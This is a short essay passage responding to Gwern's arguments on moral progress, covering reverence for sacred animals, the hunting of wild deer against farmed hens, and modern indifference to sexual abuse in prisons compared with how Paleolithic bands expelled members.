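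Sacred animals are a less convincing example. Gwern asks whether snakes, which many ancient peoples revered, are better off now that people see them as merely animals. But someone who spares a snake because it belongs to a god may not care about the snake at all, and would presumably kill it if the god asked. The same caution applies to hunting. A deer that a forager kills has lived freely, unlike a hen in a modern farm shed, but the forager may have left it free only because he had no way to cage and feed it.

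Modern intolerance of violence is weaker when the victims are prisoners. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in American prisons and jails in 2008, and notes that television dramas use the threat of prison rape as a joke. Most viewers would be horrified to see it happen to a neighbor. They may think prisoners deserve less protection, or they may just never have to see the abuse. A Paleolithic band that wanted to be rid of a man had to drive him out, walk away from him or kill him, and everyone in it knew what had happened to him.
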